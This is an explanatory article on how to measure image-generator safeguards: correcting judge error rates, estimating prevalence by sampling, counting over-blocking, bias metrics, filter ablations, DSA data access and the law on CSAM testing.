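Suppose a judge with 90% recall and 98% specificity flags 3% of a model's images as unsafe. The true rate of unsafe images is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 images, about 114 would be unsafe. The judge would catch 102 of them and wrongly flag 198 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

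When unsafe images are rare, this correction depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the company estimated that rate from 200 acceptable images and the judge flagged four of them, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected rate of unsafe images could be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. Labelling several thousand acceptable images would narrow this range considerably and would cost much less than training another model.

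The judge's error rates must also be measured on images like those in the test. A judge that rarely flags holiday photos by mistake may often flag harmless images made from violent prompts. If it detects realistic wounds more reliably than blurred ones, the correction needs a separate recall figure for each model.

An overall accuracy such as Zhang's 91.8% isn't enough for this correction, because it combines the two kinds of mistake. Counting by prompt complicates the correction further. If a judge wrongly flagged 8% of acceptable images, about 15% of prompts that produced two acceptable images would still count as successes.

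### How much harm reaches the platform?

The most direct way to measure how much forbidden content is on a platform is to draw a random sample of posts, have people label them, and calculate the prevalence, the share of all content that breaks a given rule. No set of test prompts can measure this, because it depends on what people actually ask for and share.

A random sample has a margin of error that anyone can calculate. If *p* is the share found in a sample of *n* items, the usual 95% interval is approximately:

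*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 images that appeared to show children among the 20,000 Grok images it sampled at random. That is 0.505%, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.41% to 0.60%, which implies about 19,000 to 28,000 such images among all 4.6 million.

This interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for labelling errors. In a sample of 20,000 images, a tool that wrongly flagged 0.25% of them would add 50 false cases. When the total is as small as 101, people therefore need to check every flagged image, and they should also check some of the unflagged ones for missed cases.

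If a sample of 20,000 contained no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.015%, or nearly 700 images out of 4.6 million. This limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.

If only 0.01% of posts violate the rules, reviewers would have to label almost a million to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its value. A company can reduce this work by sampling suspicious posts more heavily. For example, if a classifier gives 10,000 out of a million posts a high score, reviewers might label 500 of these and find 100 unsafe, so the whole group would contain about 2,000 unsafe posts. If they also label 5,000 of the remaining 990,000 and find none, those could still include up to about 600. The total is therefore probably between 1,650 and 2,950. A simple random sample of 5,500 posts would probably have included about 11 unsafe ones, giving a wider range of 1,000 to 3,600.

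The low-scoring group is essential because reviewers who checked only high-scoring content would miss any violations that the classifier scored low. The violation rates that platforms publish often have this weakness. Roblox's figure of 0.01%, for example, counts violations that its systems detected, so a filter that missed more violations would have produced a lower figure.

Prevalence also gives every post equal weight, so a fake nude that a whole school has seen counts the same as one that nobody opened. Sampling views instead of posts corrects for that, but neither method measures the harm to the person in the picture. A platform also needs to know how quickly it removes such pictures after a complaint and how often copies reappear.

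### What the filters wrongly block

A company can reduce almost any measure of harm by blocking more, so it should also measure over-blocking. Lan Gao, Nick Feamster and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied the problem from the users' side, analysing the public policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation in such tools.

Most of the companies described what they prohibit, but often scattered the details across terms of service, FAQs and support pages. Few explained how to report a problem or appeal a decision. On Reddit, users generally agreed that the filters stopped obviously malicious content, but complained that they also blocked violence in historical and fantasy fiction, blocked ambiguous words, and gave different results for identical requests. One user stopped using the tool because they were "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings".

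The researchers recommend clearer policies, specific explanations, easier appeals and more warnings instead of blocks. They also want companies to publish their lists of banned terms. Publishing the lists would help a novelist who can't tell which word caused a refusal, but it would help someone trying to get around the filter just as much. Telling the novelist which rule the request broke would solve most of the problem with less risk.

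These complaints show what kinds of acceptable requests the filters block, but not how often. People post when something annoys them, so the complaints don't show how many requests went through without trouble, and some blocked users may have given up without posting. Readers also can't always see the full prompt, so some of the blocks may have been correct. The posts are even weaker evidence about what the filters miss, since few people complain that a filter let them make something forbidden.

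Complaints are a good source of test cases, though. A company can collect acceptable requests like those users complain were refused, such as requests for a battle scene or a medical diagram, and count how many its service refuses. It should send each request several times, because the outcome may vary.

A service can also review a random sample of real blocks. Suppose it blocks 20,000 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 300 of 500 sampled blocks were mistakes. This suggests that about 12,000 acceptable requests were blocked, which is 60% of all blocks but only about 1.2% of acceptable requests. Both percentages are correct, but a company that wants to look careful will quote the second, while its critics will prefer the first.

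Safeguards inside the model don't refuse requests, so their mistakes appear as worse pictures. Zhang and colleagues tested nine such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. MACE gave some of the strongest protection, but it lowered a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts from 31.0 to 25.1. A tester who counted only unsafe images and refusals would miss this drop.

### Measuring bias

Bias needs its own measures because it shows up only across many images. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google, 2023) proposes a framework for measuring it. The paper suggests using entropy to measure how varied a model's images are, and normalised pointwise mutual information (nPMI) to measure how strongly a group is associated with a visual feature.

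Suppose a model makes 100 images for the prompt "a nurse", and labellers record each nurse's apparent gender and whether the nurse wears a stethoscope:

| | Stethoscope | No stethoscope | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| Men | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Entropy depends only on the totals for each group. If *p*ᵢ is the share of images showing group *i*, then:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ × log *p*ᵢ

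With logarithms to base 2, the result is −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2), or about 0.72. An even split between two groups would give 1, and a hundred women would give 0. The measure doesn't reflect which group is larger, so 80 men and 20 women would also score 0.72. It also doesn't account for whether variety suits the prompt, so a model that drew some popes as women would score higher than one that drew them all as men.

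nPMI compares how often two things appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

nPMI = log[P(both) ÷ (P(group) × P(feature))] ÷ −log P(both)

The nPMI runs from −1 (never together) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Men with stethoscopes make up 15% of the images. If gender and stethoscopes were unrelated, men with stethoscopes would make up 20% × 40%, or 8%. Their nPMI is log(0.15 ÷ 0.08) ÷ −log 0.15, or about 0.33. For women with stethoscopes, it is about −0.18. The model therefore tends to show male nurses with the equipment that viewers may associate with doctors. Counting only men and women would not reveal this.

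Hao and colleagues applied these measures to 40,904 images from a model trained on filtered data. For prompts that didn't mention gender, men appeared more often than women by 11.5 percentage points. Sexual prompts produced more women than men, and violent prompts produced more men than women, so adding women everywhere would have corrected the overall total but made the sexual images more lopsided. They report entropies of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.25 for the three groups of prompts but not the base of the logarithm, so these can't be compared with the nurses' score.

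The stereotype test used requests for the face of a person from each country. Head coverings had an nPMI of 0.36 with Arab countries and −0.11 with the others, which shows an association. To find out whether the model exaggerates it, a tester would have to compare the pictures with the training data or with how people in those countries dress.

The researchers also asked whether a filter for sexual content treated men and women equally. They blocked the 5% of images with the highest scores:

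| Images compared | Women blocked | Men blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| From prompts that didn't mention gender | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| From all prompts that specified it | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| From matched pairs, such as "a female doctor" and "a male doctor" | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The filter blocked women more often in the first comparison and men more often in the last, so the answer depends on the prompts. These figures don't show how many of the blocks were mistakes, since nobody labelled the blocked images by hand. Many probably were, because the threshold was only about 0.09 out of 1, and a rule that blocks the top-scoring 5% of test images will do so even if all of them are harmless.

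### Which safeguard deserves the credit?

Platforms usually run several safeguards at once. The simplest way to find out what each one contributes is to remove it, leave everything else the same and repeat the test. Nandwana and colleagues did this with the components of Roblox Guard's training.

The effects of safeguards can be hard to add up when they overlap. In Zhang's test of filters, the word list alone lowered the success rate by 67 percentage points, the text classifier by 62, and the two image classifiers by 28 and 13. These reductions total 170 points, but the four filters together lowered the rate by 70, because they mostly stopped the same prompts. Adding the other three to the word list lowered the rate by three more points, so the credit each filter gets depends on the order in which the company counts them.

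The experiment in *No Safe Dose* was much easier to interpret, because filtering the data and switching to the safety-trained text encoder each had nearly the same effect with or without the other. Together they lowered the unsafe generation rate by 11 points, of which about 3.7 can fairly be credited to the filtering and 7.3 to the encoder. The researchers could calculate this split only because they had trained all four combinations of the two measures.

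A company can't responsibly switch off the CSAM filter on a live service to see what happens. It can replay old prompts on a closed copy of the system, where no user gets the results. It can also run a new filter without letting it block anything, and record what it would have blocked. Neither method shows how users would react, for example by rewording a request or going to another site.

A company can test a new safeguard with a staged release, giving it to a random group of accounts first and comparing them with the rest. It should choose accounts instead of individual requests, because someone who is refused may try again. If one image in a thousand is unsafe and the safeguard halves that rate, a comparison of 100,000 images from each group would find about 100 unsafe images without the safeguard and 50 with it, a clear difference. With 5,000 images from each, it would find about five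 against two or three, which could easily be chance. People in each group also see images made in the other, so counting the unsafe images people see would understate the benefit.

Simple before-and-after comparisons are much weaker evidence. In less than a week, X both limited Grok's image tool to paying users and banned revealing edits of real people, so comparing early January with February could not separate the effects of the two changes. Publicity and the threat of prosecution may also have discouraged some users.

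### What outsiders can check

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a public generator and count the results, as Balestrio did with two commercial models. This tests the whole service as users experience it, but it can't show which layer stopped a request, how common such requests are, or whether the company will soon change the model.

Outsiders depend largely on what companies publish for figures from inside the platform. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms, apart from small ones, to publish regular reports on their moderation, including indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest must report twice a year, and the first reports in a common format were due in early 2026. But much of the data in these reports is counts of removals, which are ambiguous. If a platform removes 50% more pictures than the year before, its filter may have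 improved or its users may have made more forbidden pictures. Estimating the prevalence of forbidden pictures from a random sample would show which had happened.

Since 29 October 2025, the same law has also let researchers apply to national regulators for unpublished data from very large platforms, though not from smaller ones. They can use the data to study the risks these platforms create in the EU and whether the companies' countermeasures are adequate. In principle, a research team could request a random sample of blocked and published images with their classifier scores, and calculate the filter's recall and false positive rate for itself. The team must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, and a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would put its security or trade secrets at risk.

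A legal right to data also needs enforcement. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches, including its failure to give researchers proper access to public data.

### Testing for illegal images

Safeguards against CSAM, the most serious category, are the hardest to test because trying to generate it can itself be a crime. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, says that most companies have therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

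One indirect method is to test separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult. According to Mithani, the child safety organisation Thorn suggests that a model that can do both should be considered capable of combining them. Researchers can also test whether a model combines harmless things. Elissa Redmiles told Mithani that her team had filtered out about 94% of the pictures of children from a model's training data, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. This is evidence that partial filtering doesn't prevent combinations, but it can't show how often a particular product would generate abuse images or whether its filters would catch them.

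Britain has changed its law so that direct testing can be permitted, but the change does not itself authorise anyone to test. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. A government factsheet, also called *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), describes this as a "delegated power". The power came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed. A company that tested a model without authorisation under such regulations would still risk prosecution.

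In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained that the power would cover tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. The power also matters because the same Act creates a new offence of possessing or supplying a model optimised to make CSAM, punishable by up to five years in prison. Without a defence, an organisation that obtained such a model to study it could be committing that offence.

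AISI expects the government to authorise a small number of organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It planned to work with the Home Office on conditions to stop material from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. Those conditions matter because the tests could create the images the law is meant to prevent, and someone might pose as a tester. AISI also warns that checks on a base model before release cannot fully prevent misuse.

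Mithani reported in September 2025 that no US federal law protected companies or researchers who test models for CSAM. Arkansas had an exception for adversarial testing, but it gave no protection against federal charges. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford proposed a narrow federal exemption, perhaps limited to a company's employees and contractors so that abusers couldn't claim it. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes a similar safe harbour in state law for good-faith prevention work.

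An exemption helps only companies that want to test. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the UK's change but notes that permitting tests "is not the same as requiring them".
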